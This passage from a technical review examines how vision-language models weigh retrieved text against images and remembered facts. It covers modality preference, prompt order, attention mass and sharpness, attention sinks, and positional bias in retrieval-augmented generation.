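| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 41 | 15.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 89 | 4.09 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 89 | 80 | −5.34 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93 | 77 | −9.17 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has by far the largest gap in favour of images because it so rarely followed text. It still followed images less often than either LLaVA model did. Following the passage isn't always a mistake, because the passage gave the right answer when the model's memory was wrong. The screening also left each model with a different set of questions, so comparisons between models are only rough.

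The second dataset, NQ-SWAP, replaces the answer in real passages with another name. The models differed in a similar way there, at 22.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.80 for GPT-5.4, −9.75 for the larger LLaVA and −34.17 for the smaller one.

Three of the open models, including the smaller LLaVA, transcribed the rendered passages almost perfectly, so poor reading doesn't explain these gaps. How a model processes the image seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B its images in LLaVA's format, as small square tiles plus an overview, its gap on NQ-SWAP went from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's. The reverse change, resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule, moved LLaVA's gap only from −34.92 to −30.91. The tiles may also have lowered Qwen's gap by making the print harder to read.

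Another test gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. The smaller LLaVA followed the text about 90% of the time and the image about 2%, although it had followed an image on its own 77% of the time. A model can therefore follow an image when nothing in the prompt contradicts it, but rarely follow it when a text passage does.

For many models, the outcome depended on whether the text or the image came last. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −68.98 when the text came last and 73.82 when the image came last. Reversing the order changed the sign of the gap in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of the 13 on NQ-SWAP. Most of the open models that switched followed whichever passage came last, closest to the question.

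The count for NQ-SWAP is less certain. OmniVinci, one of the six, only moved from 0.94 to −0.77, so it showed no real preference either way. The paper's tables give different signs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image first, and if the negative value is right, the count is seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured the image in both orders on both datasets, and both LLaVA models favoured the text throughout.

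Deng and colleagues found the opposite order effect in Phi-3.5, which followed text more when it came before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. They tested order only on that model, with photographs and documents of a different kind, so there may be no general rule about which position gives text more influence.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a correct retrieved passage is text or an image. They took 170 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages, and placed the correct passage, as either text or an image, among nine text distractors. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. With the correct passage in the middle, where models often overlook text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher when that passage was an image than when it was text.

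However, the gain could be explained by the fact alone that a single image stands out among nine text passages. Rendering one of the distractors as an image instead would test this. If the model then copied from that distractor more often, the benefit would come from standing out. A working system also couldn't use the effect directly, because it doesn't know in advance which passage is correct.

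### A painting named or shown

In the test of text against memory by Paraselli and colleagues, the prompt gives a false statement about, say, a painting, identifies the painting by name or by picture, and asks who made it. The table gives the share of answers that came from memory, in per cent, when the prompt named the subject and when it showed a picture:

| Fact | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, named | pictured | Gemma-3-12B, named | pictured | Gemma-3-27B, named | pictured |
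|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist of an artwork | 3.95 | 52.19 | 5.56 | 37.41 | 13.10 | 6.67 |
| Country of a building | 21.81 | 34.80 | 2.23 | 83.04 | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Celebrity's occupation | 25.61 | 60.67 | 9.65 | 24.56 | 11.57 | 13.22 |
| Celebrity's birth year | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

When the text gave a false artist for an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always repeated it if the prompt named the artwork, but gave the artist it had learned in training about half the time if the prompt showed the artwork. For birth years, showing the subject instead of naming it made no difference. The effect was largest for facts closely tied to a subject's identity.

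After screening for remembered facts, only 228 of 9,442 artist pairings remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered from memory in 9 of these when given the name and in 119 when given the picture. The finding applies to subjects the model has already learned well. For most of the encyclopedic questions described earlier, models have no correct answer in memory.

Paraselli and colleagues propose that the difference comes from how many layers the model needs to recognise a picture. Each layer of the language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Earlier research found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts to the tokens of a name. By the middle of the model, the tokens of "Mona Lisa" might encode that Leonardo painted it, and later layers can use this to answer a question about the painter.

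The proposed mechanism is that when retrieved text contradicts such a fact, the tokens of a painting's name attend to the text in the early layers, the conflict weakens the MLPs' contribution, and the model gives the retrieved answer. A picture's tokens would need more layers to represent the painting in a form that resembles its name. By the time they match the painting mentioned in the text, it would be too late to stop the MLPs from supplying the remembered artist.

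To test the first part, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the retrieved text, from the first layer up to layer $k$, and left all other attention intact. They then tracked the margin between the remembered answer $y_p$ and the retrieved answer $y_c$:

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

Blocking this attention moved the margin strongly towards the remembered answer for names, but only a little for pictures. This is what we would expect if the image tokens had been getting little information from the text.

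They then repeated the test but restored the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from an unblocked run. This is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. For names, the patch removed most of the shift, so the retrieved text had been acting largely by suppressing those MLPs, not just by supplying a rival answer.

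The evidence that late recognition is the cause is less direct. Paraselli and colleagues took the image tokens' states from a later layer, in a run without conflicting text, and inserted them at the first layer. This gives the model an image it has, in effect, already recognised. Answers from memory dropped close to the level for names.

That result could also occur if the inserted states damaged the model's ability to recognise the painting. The retrieved text describes only one painting, so a model that doesn't recognise the picture can still copy the artist from the text, and would give the retrieved answer more often. Checking whether the patched model still names the right artist without retrieved text would settle this. Damaged recognition could also explain why the preference for memory shrank in an experiment that disabled MLPs over the image tokens.

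Paraselli and colleagues found some independent support by changing the prompt. They replaced the subject's name in the retrieved text with a photograph, so that the text said where "the entity pictured" is located. All three models they tested answered from memory less often when the question used the same photograph. The effect was weaker with a different photograph of the same subject, which suggests that the model needs a close match between the two photographs early on. Asking the model to identify the subject and reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

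Gemma-3-27B is the exception among the seven models. Across the eight kinds of fact, the share of its answers that came from memory rose by at most 1.65 points when a picture replaced the name, and for artists it fell by 6.43. When Paraselli and colleagues repeated the attention-blocking test on this model, the margin moved towards memory for pictures as well as names. Here the retrieved text evidently does suppress remembered facts about a pictured subject, so the exception fits the proposed mechanism. It is unclear why this model differs, but size alone can't be the reason, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B still answered from memory more often for pictured buildings (55.51%) than for named ones (35.17%).

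This kind of suppression can occur only if the retrieved text comes before the image, as it did in these prompts, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later text.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments put different things in the image and set different sources against each other:

| Experiment | What the image contains | What disagrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
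| Deng and colleagues | The answer, usually as something visible | Text and image | Most models follow false text on photographs |
| *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* | A printed passage | Passage and memory, or two passages | Depends on the model and the order |
| Paraselli and colleagues | The subject, but not the answer | Text and memory | Models follow text less when the subject is pictured |

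We can't infer from Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for passages rendered as images whether it would trust an X-ray over a report. The model only has to read the answer in a rendered passage, but it has to recognise what is in a photograph or an X-ray. Lee and colleagues list photographs and charts among the things they did not test.

*TokenSwap* (2026) splits the performance lost when images replace text into the loss from rendering the text as an image and the loss from replacing that rendered text with a natural image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that even the first loss varies with the task, and that the way the text is rendered can distort the measurement.

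In the experiment with the paintings, the text conflicted with the model's memory. The text was always false, so rejecting it was right. But people often add retrieval to supply facts newer than the model's training, and the same tendency to reject the text would then make the model ignore a correct update.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-v1.6 are two names for the same family, which supplied three of Deng and colleagues' ten models. This family prefers text in both experiments. The text preference ratio (TPR) and the gap $G$ for two competing passages are nearly the same measure on different scales, with $G = 100 - 2 \times TPR$ when TPR is in per cent. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio of 85.52% for false text about photographs converts to a gap of about −71, and the smaller LLaVA scored around −95 with two passages from ConflictQA.

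GPT-4o is less consistent and can favour the image in one set-up and the text in another. Its ratio of 27.09% converts to a gap of about 46 in favour of the image, but with two passages the gap was 4.40 when the image came first and −19.05 when the text came first.

Which source a model follows also depends on how clearly each one presents its answer. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3 on increasingly blurred images. The model's accuracy from the image alone declined slowly, but when the prompt also contained conflicting text, the model switched sharply from the image's answer to the text's.

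Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, blurred the images or scrambled characters in the text and found that the effect on which source models preferred depends on the task. In one task, an image showed one arithmetic word problem and the text gave a different one. In the other, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. The researchers measured preference by comparing the average log-probability per token of the two answers.

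On the arithmetic problems, five of six open models shifted more when the text became hard to read than when the image did. On the charts, all six shifted more when the image became hard to read. The written answers of GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on charts. The reversal between the two tasks remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy on its own.

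It also remained when they replaced each chart with an image of a plain table, so the contrast between print and graphics can't be the whole explanation. Another difference between the tasks may matter more. The arithmetic prompt contains two unrelated problems, and the model has to choose which one to solve, whereas the chart prompt contains one question and two pieces of evidence. The chart prompt is closer to what a model receives when a retriever adds a document to a question about an image.

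## What happens to attention on the image when retrieved text is added?

Adding retrieved text lowers the share of attention that a VLM gives to the image, partly because a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens. Two teams also report that the attention left on the image spreads out or moves to an irrelevant part of it, which prompt length can't easily explain. Both teams blame these changes for correct answers turning wrong, although one of them found the same attention pattern when the model answered correctly.

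### Mass and sharpness

Jung and Wang measure how much attention the image gets and how concentrated it is. They take the attention weights $A_j$ from the last token of the prompt, at the step where the model predicts the first token of its answer. If $V$ is the set of image tokens, visual attention mass and visual attention sharpness are

$$M_{vis} = \sum_{j \in V} A_j, \qquad S_{vis} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j \in V} \hat{A}_j \log \hat{A}_j}{\log |V|}, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j}{M_{vis}}$$

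Dividing by $M_{vis}$ makes the attention weights on the image tokens sum to 1. The fraction is the entropy of those weights, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by the maximum entropy for that number of tokens. Sharpness is therefore 0 when every image token gets equal attention and 1 when a single token gets all of it.

Here are both measures for an image of only four tokens:

| Attention on the four image tokens | Mass | Sharpness |
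|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.28, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.14, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

In the second row, dividing the weights by the mass gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.940 and the maximum for four tokens is log 4 = 1.386, so the sharpness is 1 − 0.940/1.386 = 0.32. Each weight in the last row is half the corresponding weight in the second, so the mass is also half as large, but the sharpness is the same.

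Neither measure records which part of the image the model attends to, so a model that concentrates on a blank corner of an X-ray can score as high as one that concentrates on the nodule.

### How much of the change is dilution?

Adding retrieved text reduces the image's share of attention even if the image tokens' attention scores don't change. If all tokens have equal scores, adding 1,350 retrieved tokens to a prompt with 600 image tokens and 50 question tokens cuts the image's share from 92% to 30%.

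In real models, each text token usually gets more attention than each image token, which makes the dilution worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention per token across the layers of several VLMs in *Seeing but Not Believing* and found that image tokens consistently received less than text tokens. If each text token in the example had twice the weight of an image token, the image's share of attention would fall from 86% to 18%.

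Dilution can't lower sharpness, however. Let $s_j$ be the score of image token $j$ before the softmax, and $Z$ the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens in the prompt, including the retrieved text. Then

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}/Z}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_k}/Z} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_k}}$$

The softmax denominator $Z$ cancels in the ratio of any two image tokens' attention weights, so that ratio doesn't depend directly on the retrieved text's scores. If retrieved text makes an attention head's distribution over the image tokens less sharp, the image tokens' scores must have changed relative to one another.

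Each score compares the last token's query with an image token's key. When the image comes first in the prompt, the causal mask prevents later text from affecting what the image tokens contain. That leaves two explanations. The last token has drawn information from the documents, so its query is different, or the extra text has moved it further from the image, which matters because models encode position in a way that makes scores depend partly on distance. (If the documents come before the image, they can change the image tokens as well.)

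Testing unrelated text of the same length would help to separate these explanations. If it lowered sharpness as much as the real documents did, the documents' subject matter would have little to do with the effect. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) uses a closer match, comparing attention layer by layer for two versions of a prompt that differ only in whether the document gives a true or false answer. The versions are about the same length, so dilution should hardly differ between them.

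The argument about sharpness holds for one attention head at a time. If researchers average the heads' weights before computing sharpness, dilution can affect the result again. Suppose two heads each give the four-token image a mass of 0.40, but one puts all of it on the first token and the other spreads it evenly. The sharpness of their average is 0.23. If retrieved text then draws attention away from the image only in the first head, reducing its mass there to 0.10, the average is mostly the second head's even spread. Its sharpness falls to 0.04, even though neither head has changed how it divides attention within the image. Jung and Wang define their measures separately for each head, which avoids the problem provided they average only after computing sharpness.

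### Attention in the last layer

Zhao and colleagues measured the image's share of attention on OK-VQA, with and without an oracle passage. They averaged it over all heads in the last layer during answer generation. Adding the passage reduced attention to the image by 12.1% to 41.1% across several model families. They call this cross-modal attention distraction and describe it as the text suppressing the image.

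The dilution that happens whenever a prompt gets longer could account for falls of this size, without any further suppression of attention to the image. If these are relative falls, and the image tokens' scores stayed the same, the retrieved text would need a total weight equal to 14% of the weight of everything else in the prompt for the smallest fall and 70% for the largest. In a LLaVA-1.5 prompt with 576 image tokens and 50 others, where every token scores equally, that means about 86 and 437 tokens of retrieved text, respectively. A single passage can easily be that long.

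Attention to the image also fell across the whole dataset, where average accuracy rose for all four of the main models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The models evidently still answered most questions correctly while attending less to the image.

Attention to the image varies by layer, so it matters which layer researchers measure. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, Liu and colleagues found that the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the regions needed to answer the question. If the model gets most of its visual information in those later layers, attention in the last layer may not show whether retrieved text interfered. However, *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026), discussed below, treats the final layer as the point where the model has fully combined image and text.

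Differences between layers may also explain why the team that developed ALFAR, a method for making better use of retrieved text, reached the opposite diagnosis. According to Zhao and colleagues, that team found that models gave too much attention to the image in early layers and too little to the parts of the text that contain the answer. A model could do this in its early layers and still give the image less attention in its last layer when text is added.

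### Where attention goes within the image

Zhao and colleagues also claim that retrieved text shifts attention within the image. Their heatmaps colour each part of an image by the attention it gets. Without retrieved text, the model attends to the objects relevant to the question, but when the text is added, its attention moves to the background or to irrelevant objects. Zhao and colleagues call this intra-image attention distraction.

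To make these heatmaps, they first removed attention sinks, which are tokens that get a lot of attention whatever the question is. Punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a prompt are known attention sinks in language models. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image tokens that behave similarly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same patches, mostly in the background, drew attention whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup".

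Kang and colleagues identify sinks from the token's internal state $x$, a list of $D$ numbers. In a sink, a few particular entries are extremely large, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533. A token counts as a sink if

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}} \geq 20$$

so one of those entries must be at least 20 times the typical size of an entry in $x$. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the image sinks, the model's performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop.

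This is possible because a token's contribution to the next layer depends on both its attention weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. Kang and colleagues found that sinks contribute much less than other image tokens despite their high weights. Some of the image's attention mass therefore carries little information, and losing it would do little harm. Sinks can also distort sharpness. If the token with a weight of 0.28 in the four-token example were a sink, the image would have a sharpness of 0.32 only because of a patch that the model barely uses. The other three tokens have equal weights, so without that patch the sharpness would be 0.

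Zhao and colleagues remove attention sinks because they found the same sink pattern with and without retrieved text, which hides differences elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to compare the remaining tokens, but the shared pattern also means that the most-attended places in the image did not move. The reported shift concerns only attention to the remaining tokens.

Some of the sinks may also hold useful information. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish sinks that arise inside the language model from those that come from the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B typically has three to five encoder sinks per image. Each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. When the researchers translated encoder sinks from 300 pictures of cats into words, the words were strongly associated with "cat", while other image tokens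 produced far fewer related words. The model did well on questions about a scene as a whole when given only the encoder sinks, but it did better on questions about local details without them.

Zhao and colleagues remove both kinds of sink because they argue that knowledge-based questions depend on local details. This reasoning doesn't fit one of their own examples well. The question asks what it is called when a player misses the ball "in the pictured game", and a model could recognise the game from the scene as a whole. Encoder sinks seem to carry information about the whole scene, so a heatmap without them may understate the model's attention to the game.

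The choice of heads could affect the heatmaps too. Zhao and colleagues follow the method of Kang and colleagues, who discard any head with less than 0.2 of its attention on the image, then keep the heads with the smallest share of that image attention on sinks. Dilution can push a head below the cut-off, for example from 0.25 without retrieved text to 0.15 with it, even if its attention within the image hasn't moved. If Zhao and colleagues chose heads separately for each prompt, the two heatmaps might come from different heads, and attention could seem to move when it hadn't.

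The evidence for this shift consists of selected examples, which is its main limitation. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often attention leaves the relevant region across a dataset, or how far it moves. Liu and colleagues didn't study retrieval, but their method could measure this. They used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the part of each image that contains the evidence, and compared attention inside and outside the marked regions. Repeating this comparison with and without retrieved text would show whether the examples are typical.

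The examples also differ in which retrieved words get the most attention. In one set, the three passage tokens with the most attention were mostly function words, numbers or irrelevant terms. In another, where Zhao and colleagues had removed the image, the words that supported the answer got the most. The function words may themselves be attention sinks, so their high attention doesn't necessarily mean that the model used them.

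### Attention maps in medical models

The two papers by Xia and colleagues on medical VLMs also include attention maps, but these compare a model before and after training designed to reduce over-reliance, so they don't isolate the effect of adding retrieved text.

*RULE* shows an attention map for one randomly selected case. After training, the model gave less attention to the retrieved reports and more to the question. Across the three datasets, the over-reliance ratio fell by an average of 47.3%. The researchers interpret the map as the model relying more on its own knowledge. They don't report that attention to the image rose in this case, so the errors may have fallen without the model looking at the image more.

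The map in *MMed-RAG* shows increased attention to the image after training. Xia and colleagues also write that the original model focused on the retrieved answers even when they were wrong. Their training was partly designed to make the model use the image, and the share of answers copied from the reports fell from 55.08% to 28.19% in the noisy-image test. The map fits that result, but like the one in *RULE*, it is an illustration, not a measurement over the test set. Training also changes much more than attention, so neither map can show that the shift in attention caused the improvement.

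### The same attention for right and wrong answers

In a more systematic comparison, Jung and Wang found that retrieved text lowered both the mass and the sharpness of visual attention in MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They acknowledge that a longer prompt should lower mass, so they put more weight on the drop in sharpness, which they take as a sign that the text makes visual attention "diffuse".

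Jung and Wang then compared two groups of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, those it got right with retrieved text and those the text had turned from right to wrong. Attention mass and sharpness had similar distributions in both groups, which they describe as "statistically indistinguishable". They conclude that the model is effectively blind to the image whenever it has retrieved text. Many of its correct answers, they argue, come from copying text that happens to be right, which they call the "Illusion of Success".

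The matching profiles don't establish this. We would expect them if the model ignored the image in both groups, but also if mass and sharpness can't distinguish proper use of the text from misuse. A model can give the image less attention and still extract the relevant information from it. When a retrieved article identifies the monastery in a photograph, paying less attention to the building may be appropriate.

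The task makes the copying explanation especially doubtful. FACET is the only dataset on which Jung and Wang report results for Qwen2.5-VL, and its gender-neutral articles contain no pronouns to copy. If the comparison used FACET, the correct pronouns must have come from the image or from stereotypes. The model's accuracy was also almost the same with the articles as without them, which is hard to explain if the articles kept the model from using the image, unless most of its answers were already guesses.

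Measuring attention at the first token is also a problem for FACET. The model's story could begin with "The" or "At", and the choice between "he" and "she" comes later unless the story opens with a name or a pronoun. Attention could therefore be identical in the two groups at the first token and still differ at the pronoun, where the mistake occurs. The first token would be the right place to measure attention for a yes-or-no question.

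Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there isn't one. Jung and Wang don't name a statistical test in their discussion of the result. On FACET, only about 4.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers went from right to wrong, so one group would be far smaller than the other and a modest difference could go unnoticed. A more informative result would be the probability that a randomly chosen failure has lower attention mass than a randomly chosen success, with a confidence interval. A narrow interval around 50% would support the claim that the groups match.

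Even without retrieved text, attention is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right:

- *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B and found no significant drop in visual attention mass in the hallucinated ones.
- *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case in which mass peaked at the very layer that produced the hallucinated word.
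- *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct. In about 15% of the 100 failures examined, LLaVA-1.5 attended to the right object and still gave the wrong answer. In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly on questions like "Is this a rainy day?", which don't depend on any one part of the image.

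Attention to the relevant region doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers of models from four families attended more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports similarly strong attention to the correct region for right and wrong answers on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details of altered images, such as the legs of a three-legged animal, but miscounted them.

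Other results suggest that the location of attention is somewhat informative. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) found that, within a model series, models that attended more to the target region were more accurate. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles with several options, models gave the correct option clearly more attention than the others when they chose correctly. When they chose wrongly, they gave it about as much attention as the option they picked. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, accuracy was well below human accuracy.

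These studies didn't add retrieved documents, which could make attention more or less informative about whether a model uses the image. Still, their results make it risky to infer from low attention mass or sharpness alone that a model didn't use the image. Attention to the relevant region may be a better indicator, but Jung and Wang's two measures don't include it.

Some correct answers with retrieved text are probably not based on the image, as when a model copies the patient's own report in the X-ray task. Zhao and colleagues examined some examples that the model answered correctly with ordinary retrieval but incorrectly with their method, which restores attention to the image. In these examples, the model had often failed to attend to the relevant objects even without retrieved text, and it seemed to get the correct answer from the passage.

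To count such cases, researchers could repeat the noisy-image test from *MMed-RAG* with a clear replacement image. They could then check the attention measures by comparing mass and sharpness between answers that change with the image and those that don't.

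## How do the order and length of the prompt affect the answer?

Language models tend to use text near the start and end of a prompt more than text in the middle. When researchers move the same correct passage or chart within the prompt, accuracy usually changes by a few points, and by more when the prompt holds many items. Adding passages about the wrong subject can reduce accuracy far more, and in one test with a real retriever, it removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval.

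### Why the start and end have more influence

A model with primacy bias favors text early in the prompt, and one with recency bias favors text near the end. When a model has both biases, it makes less use of information in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace primacy to the causal mask. A token draws on an early token both directly and through the tokens in between that have already drawn on it. Each layer adds more of these indirect routes. Their paper, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proves that in a transformer made only of attention layers, influence would eventually concentrate entirely on the first token as layers are added.

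A prompt of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose every token divides its attention equally between itself and the tokens before it. The third token then draws on the three tokens in these proportions, in per cent:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Two layers | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32 | 24 | 44 |

In the second layer, the third token again takes a third of its content from each token, but half of the second token's content now comes from the first. The bottom row adds residual connections, which real transformers use to carry each token's content past the attention step. Here each layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention. The last token now has the most influence and the middle one the least.

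Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape for long prompts. With attention alone, a token that lies a fraction $x$ of the way through the prompt has, after $H$ layers, an influence of

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two or more layers, this grows without limit towards the start of the prompt. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury also measured the U-shape in Qwen2-0.5B before any training.

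Chowdhury's untrained model produced almost the same curve with rotary position encoding (RoPE) removed, which challenges the usual explanation that position encoding causes recency. Many models use RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between a query and a key then depends on the distance between them and tends to fall as the distance grows. Wu and colleagues treat this decay as a counterweight to primacy.

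Both explanations may be partly right. Scores that fall with distance could explain why a model would favour the whole of the last retrieved passage, but the spike in Chowdhury's equations can't, because it belongs only to the last token, which is usually part of an instruction. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the causal mask, residual connections and position encoding in one model. Across 30 pairings of a language model and a dataset, the average discrepancy between its predictions and the measured influence of each token was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

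These theories predict how much each token affects the output, not whether the answer is right. If they carry over to a VLM prompt in the order image, question, context, the image benefits from primacy and the retrieved text from recency. In the tests with competing passages described earlier, recency had the stronger effect on most of the open models that switched between text and image when the order changed.

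### Are correct answers coincidences of position?

Jung and Wang argue that many correct answers are "positional coincidences", in which the model copies from the end of the retrieved text, where the right answer happens to be. They support this with two results from the chest X-ray task.

Measured by ROUGE-L, MedGemma-4B's answers shared much more wording with the last part of the retrieved text than with the start or middle. Answers written without retrieval overlapped fairly evenly with all parts of the text, so the difference isn't simply because the last part resembles the way the model normally writes.

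The content of the last part could still explain the overlap. Radiologists conventionally end a report with their impression, a short summary of the main conclusions, and the model is prompted for "the primary impressions" of the X-ray. A model that processed a whole report and selected the relevant part would also reproduce wording from the end. This explanation is weaker if the profile spans all five reports joined together, since each report would have its own impression.

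For the second result, Jung and Wang divided the text into five segments and grouped the X-rays by which segment held the correct evidence. They left out X-rays with evidence in more than one segment. Both MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B were more accurate when the evidence was in the last segment. But each group contains different X-rays, and those with evidence only at the end may be easier, perhaps because the lungs are normal. Comparing the groups' closed-book scores would help check this.

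It is also unclear how the grouping fits the main experiment, which always puts the patient's own report third among the five reports. If the segments span all five, evidence from the third should rarely appear only in the last segment.

The main experiment partly tests the claim. A model that copied only from the end would be copying another patient's report, yet retrieval raised MedGemma's average score. The model may have used the patient's own report in the middle, or the last patient may have had the same findings, since the retriever selects similar cases. Replacing the middle report with one from yet another patient would separate these possibilities. If the score didn't fall, the model was not using the patient's own report.

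### Moving the same evidence

A stronger test keeps the question and the evidence fixed and changes only where the evidence appears. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is in the Spotlight*, did this with four VLMs. Each prompt contained one item with the answer and two distractors, and they placed the correct item first, in the middle or last, averaging over ten randomised runs. The items were text passages from MS MARCO, charts from a dataset called ChartQA, or pairs of images and text. These are the accuracies for passages and charts, in per cent:

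| Model | Passage first | middle | last | Chart first | middle | last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.21 | 49.63 | 50.75 | 59.11 | 55.06 | 55.93 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.82 | 38.10 | 38.82 | 48.59 | 47.90 | 51.14 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31.99 | 29.92 | 30.95 | 22.56 | 21.03 | 20.19 |
| GPT-4o | 50.83 | 45.13 | 46.79 | 73.33 | 70.59 | 81.25 |

With text passages, all four models did best when the correct passage came first, whereas Jung and Wang's X-ray models seemed to favour the end. For those four models, the last position beat the middle by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, with standard deviations of about one point, so the rise at the end of the U-shaped curve is faint. The rise is much clearer for GPT-4o on charts. Including the image-text pairs, the middle position was the worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and material. The last position was the worst in the other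 two, Llama on charts and Llama on pairs.

Position mattered more as the number of charts grew. With three charts, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.4 to 10.7 points, depending on the model. With 20, the gap was 11.8 to 15.2 points, an increase of 4.5 to 10.5 points per model. Some increase is expected by chance, because 20 averages usually spread over a wider range than three, but with a standard deviation of one point this would add only about two points. Yao and colleagues report that the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of charts, by 3 to 4 points per log unit, though their published figures give slopes from about 2 to 6 points.

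With three text passages, moving the evidence to the worst position lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.7 points out of 50.8, and the other models' scores by less. These averages may understate the effect, because a move can correct some answers while making others wrong, and the models may have known some answers already. Even so, only a minority of the correct answers here seem to depend on the evidence happening to be in a good position. If most did, moving it should have made most of them wrong. The X-ray models may depend more on position, but Jung and Wang compared different X-rays, so their results can't establish that.

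Distractors also have more influence in favoured positions. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested text-only models with five passages per question. When Qwen2.5-7B received one relevant passage and four weak distractors, its accuracy ranged from 79.00% with the relevant passage second to 82.73% with it last.

They then replaced one of the weak distractors with a hard one. They gave the model each irrelevant passage by itself, told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer, and called the passage a hard distractor if the model's probability of answering anyway was above 0.8. With the relevant passage first, accuracy fell from 80.80% without a hard distractor to 75.13% with one in third position and 72.87% with one in last position.

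Real retrievers often return relevant passages and hard distractors together. Using the strongest retrievers, Cuconasu and colleagues found at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages for over 60% of questions. When they put the highest-ranked of the top five passages in Qwen2.5-7B's favoured positions, the model scored 71.73%, against 71.00% for a random order. None of the arrangements they tried gave significantly different accuracy from a random order. A clear position bias can therefore have little effect on a model's average accuracy in a working system, because the favoured positions sometimes hold the evidence and sometimes a distractor.

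### Where the question goes

Prompts commonly put the image first, then the question, then the retrieved text. In this order, the causal mask keeps the question tokens from attending to the retrieved text. The retrieved text can still affect the answer through later tokens. In the OK-VQA prompt used by Zhao and colleagues, for example, a short instruction follows the retrieved text, and the instruction tokens can attend to everything before them. But the retrieved text can't change how the model represents the question, so it can't help the question tokens pick out the relevant part of the image.

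Putting the question last solves this and creates another problem, because the model then has to process the passage before it has seen the question. Repeating the question on both sides of the passage avoids both. Zhao and colleagues compared the three arrangements on OK-VQA, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt order | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, context | 65.46 | 63.80 |
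| Image, context, question | 68.17 | 61.92 |
| Image, question, context, question | 69.65 | 63.85 |

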